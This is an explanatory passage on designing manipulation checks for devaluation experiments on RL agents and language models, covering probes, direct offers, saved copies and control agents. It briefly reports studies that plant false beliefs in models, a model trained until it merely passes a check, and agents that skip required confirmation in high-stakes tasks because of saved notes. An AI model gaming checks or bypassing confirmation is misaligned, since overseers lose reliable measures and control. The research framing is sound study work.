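The maze experiment by Li and colleagues shows why adding a direction and removing it can give different answers. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, acted differently before the wind depending on whether the announced outcome was good or bad, even though it could not avoid the wind. The researchers measured this difference on a scale from 0, where the model chose each action equally often in both cases, to 1, where its choices did not overlap. They then removed the valence direction at three layers:

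| Model | Difference before removal | Difference after removal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before maze training | 0.239 | 0.235 | 1.8% |
| After maze training | 0.113 | 0.091 | 19.3% |

The reduction of 1.8% was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet *adding* the direction to the same model changed 3.8% of its actions, compared with at most 1% for random directions. The direction could influence the model's choices, but the model's normal response to the announcements barely depended on it at those layers.

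The maze training was reinforcement learning that reproduced a procedure from *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. After training, the direction predicted the reward still to come much better, and removing it reduced the behavioural difference by 19.3%, compared with 1.8% before training. These percentages exaggerate the change somewhat, because the difference before removal was half as large after training. But the absolute reduction also grew about fivefold, from 0.004 to 0.022. The comparison comes from a single training run, and removing the direction from the trained model still left four fifths of the behavioural difference.

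The 1.8% also does not show that the untrained model made no use of value. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the problem with the example of a network that stores the same fact in two places. If the probe reads one copy, deleting the probe's direction leaves the other intact, and a new probe can read the fact as well as before. When Jiang deleted the probe's direction in small networks that tracked things such as the depth of nested brackets, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case.

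Jiang then deleted directions until no linear probe could read the information. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. The models therefore needed the information, even though it had seemed irrelevant after a single deletion.

Li and colleagues recorded the activations after removing the direction and confirmed that it was gone. This did not show that the information was gone too, and they acknowledge that the announcement could still have influenced the model through earlier words or other layers. Training a new probe after the removal would be a better manipulation check for this kind of experiment.

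### Combining the probe with the behaviour

For an experimenter who has both a probe reading and a devaluation test, the possible results are:

| Estimated worth of the devalued outcome | Trained action | Best-supported explanation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Reduced | The devaluation worked and the action is goal-directed | The action fell for another reason |
| Lower | Unchanged | The devaluation worked but does not control the action | The probe detects the announcement, not the value |
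| Not lower | Unchanged | The devaluation failed | The probe missed the change |
| Not lower | Reduced | The probe missed the change | The procedure disrupted the agent's behaviour in general |

"Lower" means lower than both the estimate for the control outcome and the estimate in the copy without a devaluation. When the estimate falls and the action continues, the agent may have a habit or an intrinsic goal, or it may be poor at using values. Steering can help separate these explanations. If lowering the estimated value of chests further makes the agent leave keys alone, its choices respond to that value, and the original devaluation was probably too weak. If its choices don't change, the experimenter must show that the same intervention works in an agent known to be goal-directed, as steering did in Sokoban.

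If the probe's estimate does not fall, that is also a null result, and its strength as evidence of a failed devaluation depends on how reliably the probe detects successful ones. Among the 20,000 invented programs, the devaluation had failed in 56% of those that kept collecting keys. Suppose a probe wrongly reports a fall in 10% of failed devaluations. If it detects 90% of successful ones, finding no fall raises the probability of a failed devaluation from 56% to 92%. If it detects only half, the probability rises to just 70%.

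A positive control can show whether the probe is able to detect devaluation. The best control is another outcome, devalued in the same way, for which the same agent did change its behaviour. For example, an agent might stop collecting hammers after urns are devalued but keep collecting keys after chests are devalued. If the probe's estimate of worth falls for urns but stays high for chests, that is good evidence that the devaluation of chests failed. If neither estimate falls, the probe is at fault.

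Some agents never change their behaviour, whichever outcome is devalued. The experimenter then has to use a different agent with the same design and train a new probe for it, since two networks can store the same value in different ways. This is weaker evidence, because the agent that responds may also have values that are easier to read.

Probing the agent at different locations can help explain a negative result. In a program with only stored action values, a probe might find a low value at the chest but no change next to the key. That would show that the devaluation had taken effect but had not changed the values where the program makes its choice.

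## Does the agent turn the outcome down when it is offered directly?

Besides using a probe, an experimenter can find out what an outcome is worth to an agent by offering the agent that outcome directly, as in consumption tests with rats. In a direct-offer test, an artificial agent chooses between the devalued outcome and an alternative, without having to perform the trained action first.

### Four seconds to collect coins

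One test designed for people would need few changes to work on a program, because the outcomes were only pictures on a screen. In the first experiment of *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, 90 people played two games online, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin counted as 25 cents, and each choice cost 1 cent. After 200 rounds, players saw a message that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind would earn nothing.

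The participants then saw ten gold and ten silver coins and had four seconds to click on as many as they liked. On average they collected 5.41 valued coins and 0.6 devalued ones. The devaluation test then gave them ten chances to play each game without showing what they won. Roughly half the participants showed no preference for the game with the valued coins, so they were spending money for a chance to win devalued coins, which most people had just left on the screen.

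How much people kept playing did not reliably correlate with how much they avoided the devalued coins (r = 0.12, p = 0.278). If they had kept playing because the coins still attracted them, those who avoided the coins least should have persisted most. Gillan and colleagues concluded that persistence reflected habit and was unrelated to the coins' current value.

The correlation is fairly weak support for this, because nearly everyone avoided the devalued coins and the number they took varied little. The averages are better evidence. The 90 participants took about 54 devalued coins in total, so at most 18 could have taken three or more. Even if all 18 were among the 45 or so who showed no preference, at least 27 of those 45 took two or fewer. The devaluation had therefore largely worked in most of the people who persisted.

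In a second experiment with 95 new participants, however, coin collection was related to sensitivity in the devaluation test (p = 0.05), as was understanding of the instructions (p = 0.018). Some participants who persisted may still have wanted the devalued coins or misunderstood the game.

The time limit matters because clicking on a coin carried no penalty. Given a minute, someone might have cleared the whole screen. In four seconds people managed about six coins, so each worthless coin they took probably left them with one fewer valuable coin.

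### An alternative and a price

An experimenter can run a similar test on a reinforcement learning agent by placing the agent next to the devalued outcome and an equally close alternative, then ending the episode when it takes either one. Learning stays switched off during the test.

The test needs to offer an alternative because devaluation often leaves an outcome with some value. In the LoCA experiments, the reward at one terminal fell from 4 to 1. An agent that has learned of this drop should still choose 1 point over nothing, but it should turn the 1 point down if it can have 2 points elsewhere.

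A price does the same job. Suppose the only other option is nothing, and the agent has to give up some points to take the outcome. An agent that always picks the better option would respond as follows:

| Price of taking the outcome | Worth 4 to the agent (no devaluation) | Worth 2.5 (loss half registered) | Worth 1 (loss fully registered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
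| 0.5 | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
| 2 | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |
| 3 | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| 5 | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

How much an agent will give up to get the outcome shows how much it values the outcome. A single free offer would not distinguish the three agents. If an agent chooses partly at random, the experimenter can look for the amount at which it takes the outcome half the time.

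The penalty used in the test has to be one the agent has learned to avoid, such as the small penalty for each step, because an agent may ignore a kind of penalty it has never received. Distance can also act as an unintended penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, 1 point one step away is worth 0.9 and 2 points eight steps away are worth 0.86, so an agent that took the nearer, devalued outcome would be choosing correctly.

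The experimenter should make the same offers to a copy of the agent that has not had the devaluation. If the copy also prefers the alternative, perhaps because it tends to turn left, the devalued agent's refusal is weak evidence that the devaluation worked. The experimenter should also offer a choice between the alternative and nothing. DreamerV2 forgot the second target when its memory was cleared, and an agent in that state might take neither option.

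The closest existing experiment for reinforcement learning agents is in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers put agents in mazes with two objects, for 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. They gave each object a single score for each agent, with a larger gap between two scores meaning a stronger preference. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others.

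Scores like these would let an experimenter compare the devalued outcome with many alternatives at once. If devaluation worked, the score for a chest should fall relative to the scores of objects that were not devalued. But the alternatives should not look much like chests. The agents in the study also pursued unfamiliar objects that shared features with their training goal, especially its shape, so the score for a chest-shaped alternative might fall too.

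### When taking the outcome is itself a habit

Rats use partly separate brain systems to eat and to press levers. *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* reports that some dopamine pathways drive rats to seek a reward when a cue prompts them, but not to collect it. The separation is incomplete because a rat in a consumption test still has to approach the food. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* notes that the motivation to approach a food and the pleasure of its taste can change independently. Some researchers avoid this problem by putting the taste directly into the animal's mouth and watching its facial reactions.

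Still, the two systems are usually separate enough that a habit in one doesn't stop the other from responding to devaluation. In the experiment by Morrison and colleagues, devaluation did not reduce sign-tracking, but many of the rats in the devaluation group later refused sucrose completely.

An artificial agent may have no such separation. A single policy network, which turns what the agent observes into its next move, often controls everything the agent does. The key-collecting program would have used the same network to walk to keys, walk to chests and open them. If long training made walking to keys habitual, it may have made opening chests habitual too. The program might then open a chest placed in front of it out of habit, even though it has learned that chests are worthless, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the devaluation had failed.

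Approach can also become stronger with practice in animals. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) note in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* that rats that initially go to the food recess direct more of their behaviour at the lever after extended training.

The maze study leaves the same question open because it measured values by which object an agent reached first. The agents were still drawn to features of their first goal, which the study interprets as a sign that old values had persisted, but a leftover habit of walking towards certain shapes would give the same result.

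A refusal is more informative than an acceptance. If the devalued agent refuses the chest and its undevalued copy takes it, the devaluation almost certainly worked. If both take the chest, either the devaluation failed or the devalued agent was acting from habit.

The experimenter could separate these explanations by teaching the agent a new way to take what it wants, using two buttons that each deliver whatever is pictured above them. Training would use pictures of urns, barrels and crates of different values, and chests would appear only in the test. The agent could no longer walk up to a chest and open it, so a habit of doing so couldn't decide its choice.

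This extra training could change the agent, so the undevalued copy needs it too. The agent may also fail to apply the rule to a new picture. If the undevalued copy doesn't press the button for a chest, the test can't show whether the devaluation worked.

### Offer the chest, not the key

Although the puzzle is why the program keeps collecting keys, the test should offer it a chest, because the experimenter devalued chests. A program that takes a useless key may be showing the intrinsic goal that the experiment is meant to find, so taking the key would not show that the devaluation failed.

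Suppose the alternative is a gem worth 0.5 points. In one test, the program can have either the gem or the contents of an unlocked chest. In another it can have the gem or a key, in a room where it can see that there is no chest to open. Different kinds of program would choose as follows:

| Program | Chest or gem | Key or gem |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed, devaluation worked | Gem | Gem |
| Goal-directed, devaluation failed | Chest | Gem |
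| Collects keys out of habit | Gem | Key |
| Has keys as an intrinsic goal | Gem | Key |
| Takes both keys and chests out of habit | Chest | Key |

As a manipulation check, the key offer would give the wrong results. The program whose devaluation failed would pass, since even a program that values chests has no use for a key when there is no chest. The two programs with the most interesting explanations for their behaviour would fail, although both had registered the devaluation.

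Offering the chest directly classifies all of these programs correctly except the last. That program takes the chest out of habit, so devaluation appears to have failed, and the experimenter would need the buttons or a probe to distinguish habit from failed devaluation.

Which object to offer depends on the hypothesis. If the experimenter suspected that the program had come to value opening chests for its own sake, they would devalue the points. They would then have to offer points that the program could collect without opening a chest, because opening chests would be the suspected goal.

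### Why a language model's answer is not enough

The obvious check with a language model is to ask it what the outcome is worth. Suppose a model has been earning coins in a text game and then receives a message that coins are now worthless. If the experimenter asks what a coin is worth, the model will probably answer "nothing".

Asking the model what coins are worth after the announcement tests recall, which is useful because a model that answers wrongly has missed or lost the announcement. But a model can answer correctly by repeating the announcement, which is still in the conversation, and still not treat coins as worthless when it makes a decision.

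Researchers who plant false facts in language models face the same problem. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure how deeply a model believes a planted fact by testing whether the model uses it in related tasks, whether the model sticks to it when challenged, and whether it looks like genuine knowledge in the model's internal activity.

One of their false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether a model used this fact without asking it about baking temperatures. Instead, they had it write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out.

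Researchers planted 24 facts in a model by several methods. A persuasive prompt alone made the model use most of them in its work and in indirect reasoning, but it often abandoned them when told to rely on first principles or when a second model argued against them. Training on 40,000 invented documents that treated a fact as true usually made the planted fact much more robust, except when it was blatantly false. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

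For a devaluation experiment, the first of the three measures matters most. Nobody argues with the model during the test, so a belief that it would abandon in a debate may still guide its choices. The experimenter could ask the model to choose between a buyer who pays in coins and one who pays in gems, without mentioning what coins or gems are worth. A model that has only memorised the announcement might overlook the difference in value.

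Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use a stricter standard, counting a model as believing a fact from its prompt only if it acts on the fact and never names the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. By this measure, an ordinary Qwen3-8B model believed the facts 9% of the time on simple questions. It often went along with a fact but almost always mentioned where it came from. Training on documents about 10,000 other facts raised the rate to 86%, although the model still backed down when challenged more often than models trained on a single fact.

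The 9% does not mean that announced devaluations nearly always fail, because an agent that says "you told me these coins are worthless" may well believe it. Sutradhar and Roger also observed that models sometimes treated the fact as an instruction. A model might likewise stop earning coins because it took the announcement as a request to stop. It would then look goal-directed in the devaluation test even though it hadn't used the coins' value.

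They also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, but they warn that it made the scores harder to trust. Training a model until it passes a manipulation check creates the same problem, because the model may have learned only to pass the check.

Training that changes a model's answers on a questionnaire may only partly change its behaviour. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models to hold beliefs about themselves, such as that they were worthless or worthy. In most of the sets tested, models trained to believe they were worthless were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own. But their conformity did not change, and one other behaviour changed in the opposite direction from the prediction.

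### What models say they prefer and what they choose

Offering a language model a real choice seems better than asking it for a description, but many of the choices offered are hypothetical. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, count a model's decision in an imaginary trolley accident as a stated preference, because the model faces no consequences. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they had chosen.

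This suggests a way to give a language model an outcome it really receives. An action in a game could earn the model a task, and the experimenter could devalue that task by making it tedious. Wang and colleagues found that models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious (such as sorting words alphabetically) than when it was creative (such as inventing metaphors). In the direct-offer test, the model would choose its next task and then have to complete it.

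Several of their models also strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed. The researchers randomised the order and corrected for the bias. If a direct-offer test always listed the devalued outcome first, a model that always picks the second option would seem to turn that outcome down.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared three Claude models' stated preferences with their behavior. They asked each model what it would like to talk about, then let it explore four virtual rooms containing letters to answer. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

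In some sessions, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and the room with criticism only 2. In others, entering a room *earned* coins, 2 for the favourite and 20 for the criticism. Each model had ten sessions of each kind. The table gives the average number of letters read per session in the favourite room, followed by the number in the room with criticism:

| Model | Free entry | Favourite room costs most | Criticism pays most |
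|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured their stated interests when entry was free, but Sonnet 3.7 hardly did, so its statements would have been a poor guide to its choices. Rewards drew both Sonnet models to the room with criticism, so a preference shown when entry is free may not hold when there is a competing incentive.

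The results with prices are harder to interpret. Opus 4 still read most in its favourite room when entry cost ten times as much as entry to the cheapest room. But the models started with 200 coins, enough to enter the favourite room ten times, and could read several letters per visit. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save coins. Opus 4 may have liked its favourite topics enough to pay for them, or the price may have mattered little to it.

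The format of the questions also affects how closely a model's stated preferences match its choices. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to rank values such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared the rankings with the models' decisions in 3,000 written dilemmas. When one large Llama model had to choose one option every time, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the ranking questions, because this removed comparisons in which it had no clear preference.

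But when the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. They answered neutrally so often that few real choices remained. The dilemmas were also hypothetical by the standard of Wang and colleagues, so even a correlation of 0.7 shows only that two kinds of answer agree.

A direct-offer test should let the model decline to choose, and the paper should report how often it does. Suppose a model answers "no preference" to 90 of 100 offers, picks the gem in eight and picks the devalued coin in two. Reporting only that it chose the gem in 80% of the offers where it made a choice would make near-indifference look like a successful devaluation.

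Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses another comparison of two verbal measures. In a study by Ren and colleagues, models rated how happy a conversation had made them and separately said which of two conversations had made them happier. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47. Williams argues that such answers may reflect a judgement about the conversation or a role the model is playing. A model that calls a coin worthless could similarly be describing what the coin is worth to the user.

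### Did the outcome ever matter?

To measure what a language model will give up, the experimenter needs a currency. Money carries associations from what the model has read about how people value it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' choices in games with predictions from their answers to preference questions, and found the most consistent mismatch in how much money the models earned for themselves. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) avoids such associations by using abstract tokens with no value outside the experiment. But the model may have no reason to avoid losing these tokens.

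Limiting what the model can take removes the need for a currency. If its bag in the game has room for only one more item, taking a coin means giving up a gem, just as taking each worthless coin used up some of the human participants' four seconds.

A more basic problem is that the outcome may never have motivated the model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough to predict 94% of further choices. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won.

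Judges who could not see the promised outcome compared the entries. The entry written for the model's preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. In a positive control, the prompt urged the model to make a strong effort, and the resulting entry won 76.8% of the time. The improvement was reliable in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, which shows that the models could do better and that the judges could notice.

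In a devaluation experiment, one of these models might describe the outcome as now worthless and turn it down when it is offered directly, yet write just as well as before. This would not be evidence of a habit or a new goal, even though it would look like insensitivity after a successful devaluation, because the model was not writing to obtain the outcome even before the devaluation.

The outcome of a task sometimes affects how language models perform it. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the donation. Entries in the writing competition were also worse when winning would fund something harmful. Before devaluing an outcome, the experimenter should therefore check that the model works harder for it than when nothing is offered.

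## In what order should the checks be run, and how should each pattern of results be read?

An experimenter can give the key-collecting program a devaluation test, a direct offer, a probe and a reacquisition test. The order matters with a rat or a person, because any one of these could change the result of the next. The experimenter can avoid this problem with a program by running each test on a separate copy.

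### Before the devaluation test or after it?

Rat researchers usually put the consumption test last. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats had an hour to eat one of two foods, then ten minutes of extinction testing. They then returned to the feeding cages, where they could eat both foods. Mukherjee and colleagues used the same order with mice. In this order, the check can't influence the devaluation test, but it measures the animals' appetite after the test rather than during it.

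Johri and colleagues ran the check before the devaluation test. They told participants that the piggy bank for one kind of coin was full, then had them pick ten coins from a grid. The participants had therefore just practised choosing coins by their new worth, which may have encouraged some to do the same in the test. Since everyone took the check, the experiment can't show whether it had this effect.

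A late check can miss a devaluation that has worn off or indicate one that never happened. As Hauser and colleagues point out, people may infer how they felt from what they did, so someone who happened to stop pressing for crisps might conclude that they no longer wanted them. Their remedy is to run the experiment both with and without the check, which takes four groups and would double the number of animals in a rat experiment.

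Questions can affect language models too. *Don't Ask* (2026) used probes to track eight models' internal states before and after asking the models to rate them. Asking lowered the average probe score for wellbeing by 2.6 to 2.9 standard deviations, depending on which of six questions the models got. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers shape its later ones, and these order effects can differ between models and system prompts. A model that has just called coins worthless might therefore stop working for them partly because of its own answer.

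### One saved agent, several copies

Copying removes the dilemma. The experimenter saves the program straight after the devaluation and loads a fresh copy for each test:

1. Train the program. On copies, test whether it can do the maze task and whether it knows what keys are for.
2. Make two more copies. Devalue chests for one, and give the other the same experience with chests still rewarded.
3. Save both copies.
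4. Load fresh copies of each for the devaluation test, the direct offer and the probe, with learning switched off.
5. Load one further copy of each, switch learning on, and run the reacquisition test.

If the experimenter runs each test on a separate copy of the agent, no copy has been through another copy's test, and all the results describe the same agent at the same moment. Copying also makes the four-group design easy to run, since the experimenter can give one copy the direct offer before the devaluation test and compare it with a copy that had no offer.

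If a program has no memory between episodes and learning is off, it returns to the same state after every episode, so one copy could take most of the tests. The reacquisition test still needs its own copy because the program has to learn during that test.

The experimenter has to decide what a reset should remove. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) cleared the prompt and reset the optimizer, which keeps a running record of past updates during training, so that only the language model's weights would carry its history into a later test. This reset would suit a devaluation the model had learned through training. But if a message announced the devaluation, clearing the prompt would remove the devaluation too. In that case, the experimenter should restore the conversation to the point just after the announcement.

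Saved notes can also carry information from one test to the next. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told language model agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, and the agents wrote notes about this. In new sessions with high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of episodes with the notes and in less than 1% without them. Similarly, an agent that writes "coins are worthless" in its notes during a direct offer could bring that note into a devaluation test in a new conversation.

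### What copying does not solve

Copies of one trained program share every quirk that arose by chance in its training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. In some games the key never works and the player needs a hammer. They then used reinforcement learning to see whether the models would learn to switch to the hammer after the key failed.

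In 210 training runs where the models had rarely seen such a switch, 138 runs learned it for none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 fell in between. Two runs with identical settings could produce opposite results. An experimenter who tested 100 copies of one run would get nearly the same result each time and might wrongly attribute it to the training method.

The number of independently trained agents therefore matters more than the number of copies. Schulz first compared eight pairs of copies from a single starting model. In each pair, one copy received rewards that depended on its answers, and the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. The copies whose rewards depended on their answers later improved by 4.0 points more on a new task. Schulz then trained eight more starting models and ran three pairs from each. With each starting model counted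 as one observation, the advantage was 3.0 points.

Two copies trained separately also diverge, because each makes its own random choices. Schulz points out that these differences do not systematically favour either copy, whereas two animals in a pair are different individuals from the start. Repeating the split many times averages out the randomness.

A language model can also learn within a conversation while its weights are frozen. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed language models their earlier responses with a numerical reward for each, and the responses improved without any change to the weights. In the puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues with chests that changed in 5% of games, models that had not yet had reinforcement learning gave the hammer a probability of 22% after the key had failed once and 56% after it had failed twice. A few unrewarded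 actions during a devaluation test could therefore change a model's behaviour.

Withholding feedback might not be enough either. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that when models learn from past attempts and rewards in a conversation, they are closer to imitating examples than to doing reinforcement learning. If so, a conversation full of successful key collecting could prompt a model to collect another key, whatever chests are worth. Starting every trial from the same saved conversation and scoring only the first choice is safer. The undevalued copy should have the same history of key collecting, so that imitation affects both copies.

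### The design proposed by Schulz and Scheuber

Schulz and Scheuber propose, but have not run, a devaluation experiment on an AI agent that could help explain compulsive behaviour in people. It would compare two explanations of why patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for worthless outcomes. One is that their goal-directed control is weak because they have poor knowledge of which response earns which outcome. The other is that their habits are too strong.

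The experimenter would train two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, one briefly and the other for a long time. The experimenter would then devalue an outcome, either silently or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. A separate test would measure knowledge of which outcome each response earns. Finally, the experimenter would silence the network pathway that links cues directly to responses and see whether the outcome's value now affects behaviour.

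Schulz and Scheuber modelled the last step on an experiment with rats. Two theories of helplessness had predicted the same behaviour for decades. Amat and colleagues distinguished between them by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex while rats were ending shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to end the shocks, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only one of the theories had predicted.

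The main text of the proposal includes no separate check that the agent registered the devaluation. The first two rows of this table give Schulz and Scheuber's predictions, and the last two show what would happen if the devaluation failed:

| Explanation | Insensitive after brief training? | Insensitive after long training? | Knows what each response earns? | Sensitive after silencing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
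| Weak goal-directed control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Excess habit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Devaluation failed in both copies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Devaluation failed only after long training | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the devaluation failed in both copies, only the knowledge test would distinguish that failure from weak goal-directed control, so an unreliable knowledge test could lead to the wrong conclusion. The devaluation could also plausibly fail only after long training, because the agent may have stored many more memories of the outcome at its old value. That failure would be indistinguishable from excess habit until the silencing step.

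Silencing is also the step that experimenters can carry out least often. It requires an agent with separate goal-directed and habitual components, and Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current architectures rarely have them. Without silencing, only a manipulation check could distinguish a strong habit from a devaluation that failed after long training.

An invented program shows how silencing would work. It values picking up a key at 0.7 times a stored value plus 0.3 times a value it computes by planning, and it collects the key if the total is above zero. The stored value is 0.9 throughout. Silencing removes the stored part:

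| Program | Planned value, devalued copy | Planned value, undevalued copy | Which copies collect before silencing? | Which copies collect after silencing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess habit | 0 | 0.9 | Both | Only the undevalued copy |
| Does not know what keys are for | 0 | 0 | Both | Neither |
| Devaluation failed | 0.9 | 0.9 | Both | Both |

The last two programs remain insensitive after silencing because the copies of each still behave alike. But one program no longer collects keys and the other still does, so the experimenter should report how often each copy collects keys as well as the difference between the copies.

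A failure to restore sensitivity is also a null result, and the intervention may have missed the mechanism that drives the habit. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), changing activations in one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B did not reliably change how much risk it took. The paper limits this conclusion to the layer and method tested. A silencing experiment therefore needs a positive control too, such as an agent whose habit is known to depend on the silenced pathway.

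### Why the design includes a told copy

A language model might keep doing something for no reason after long practice because it has read that people form such habits. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a told copy, which is the agent as it was before training, with a prompt that describes both the training history and the devaluation.

Suppose the trained agent keeps responding for a worthless outcome. If the told copy also keeps responding after reading that it has responded thousands of times, the experimenter can't distinguish the effect of training from the effect of a description. If the told copy stops, training had an effect that the description did not. But a small model may be unable to use any such description, so the experimenter must first check on another task that the told copy can.

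Schulz and Scheuber also suggest asking language models from other developers to predict the results of the behavioural tests. If those models predict the excess-habit pattern, observing that pattern would not be good evidence that the agent had a habit. Silencing avoids this problem because it changes the network while the text stays the same.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, trained language models on recorded demonstrations of tasks. They then replaced the task description with one that made the next recorded action wrong. In most settings, the models persisted with the old action more often as training went on, although the study did not devalue anything.

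The models did this even after training on demonstrations that began by restating the task. In one case, a model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Its restatement shows it had registered the new instruction. The growth with training resembles what Schulz and Scheuber predict for excess habit. But the researchers changed which action was correct, not what an outcome was worth, so the models might still respond to devaluation.

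### Control agents and thresholds

Before testing the key-collecting program, the experimenter should run two control agents through the same procedure: one that plans with a full model of the mazes, like the planner that succeeded in the LoCA experiments, and one that has only stored values. After a successful devaluation, the planner should stop collecting keys, while the agent with stored values should continue. Both should prefer a gem to a chest, since both have learned that chests no longer give a reward.

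If the planner keeps collecting keys, the devaluation is too weak or the test can't detect its effect. If the agent with stored values stops collecting them immediately, something else must have made it stop. Perhaps the experimenter left learning on, or the devaluation rooms looked so much like the mazes that a neural network lowered the value of everything in both.

The controls should have the same inputs, learning rate and amount of training as the program, because a procedure that works in one agent may fail in another. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes a prompt meant to make language models speak more protectively. Llama 3.3 70B passed the manipulation check, but GPT-4o-mini and Qwen did not. The study could not rule out that the prompt had no influence on those two models.

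The experimenter also needs to decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results. Suppose each program gets 20 choices between a chest and a gem, and passes if it picks the gem at least 18 times. A program that chooses at random has about a 0.02% chance of passing, while one that picks the gem 95% of the time has a 92% chance. If the experimenter lowered the threshold to 12 after seeing a score of 12, a program that chooses at random would have had a 25% chance of passing.

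The controls need thresholds as well. For example, the experimenter might require the planner to collect at least 80% fewer keys than its undevalued copy, and the agent with stored values to collect no more than 10% fewer. At least 18 of 20 independently trained agents of each kind should meet their threshold. If either control fails, the experimenter should repair the procedure before interpreting any result from the program.

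### Reading the pattern of results

If both controls pass and the program still collects as many keys as its undevalued copy, the other tests can help explain why. To test outcome knowledge in a program with a world model, the experimenter can read the model's prediction of what the program could open after picking up a key. With a language model, the experimenter can ask a separate copy what it could open.

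| Learned the maze task? | Knows that keys open chests? | Chest or gem? | Probe's estimate of a chest's worth, beside a key | Key collecting once feedback returns | Best-supported reading | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | Any | Any | Training failed, so the null result says nothing about devaluation | Train the program for longer and start again |
| Yes | No | Gem | Any | Declines | Key collecting does not depend on knowing what keys are for | Test a briefly trained copy, to see whether it ever had this knowledge |
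| Yes | Yes | Chest | High | Declines | The devaluation failed | Give the program more experience of worthless chests |
| Yes | Yes | Chest | High | Continues | The devaluation failed, and old memories may be preserving the old value | Replace old memories of chests, in both copies |
| Yes | Yes | Gem | High | Declines | The program registers the loss at a chest but not beside a key | Devalue chests in rooms that look like the mazes |
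| Yes | Yes | Chest | Low | Declines | The program takes chests out of habit | Offer chests through the picture buttons |
| Yes | Yes | Gem | Low | Declines | Collecting keys is a habit or an intrinsic goal | Offer keys through the picture buttons |
| Yes | Yes | Gem | Low | Continues | Keys are a lasting intrinsic goal, or the program has stopped learning | Test whether it can learn an unrelated task |

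When the probe and the direct offer disagree, the experimenter should first test the probe on another devalued outcome, such as urns.

The control agent with only stored values, which collects keys without any record that they open chests, would produce the results in the second row. A program in the seventh row has that record and an accurate value for chests, but neither affects its behavior.

A decline in key collection once feedback returns may not distinguish a habit from a failed devaluation. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the steps needed to pick up a key lower the score by 0.01 points. For a habitual agent with stored values, the value of picking up a key falls by 10% each time, from 0.9 to below 0.01 after 43 keys. A planner whose devaluation failed lowers its estimate of a chest's value by 10% each time it opens one, so its value for keys follows the same sequence. Both agents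 would therefore stop picking up keys at the same point.

Restoring feedback also does not reliably distinguish a habit from an intrinsic goal, because further training could remove either. The picture buttons do this better. If a program uses them to choose keys over gems in a room without chests, where keys are useless, it probably values keys for themselves.

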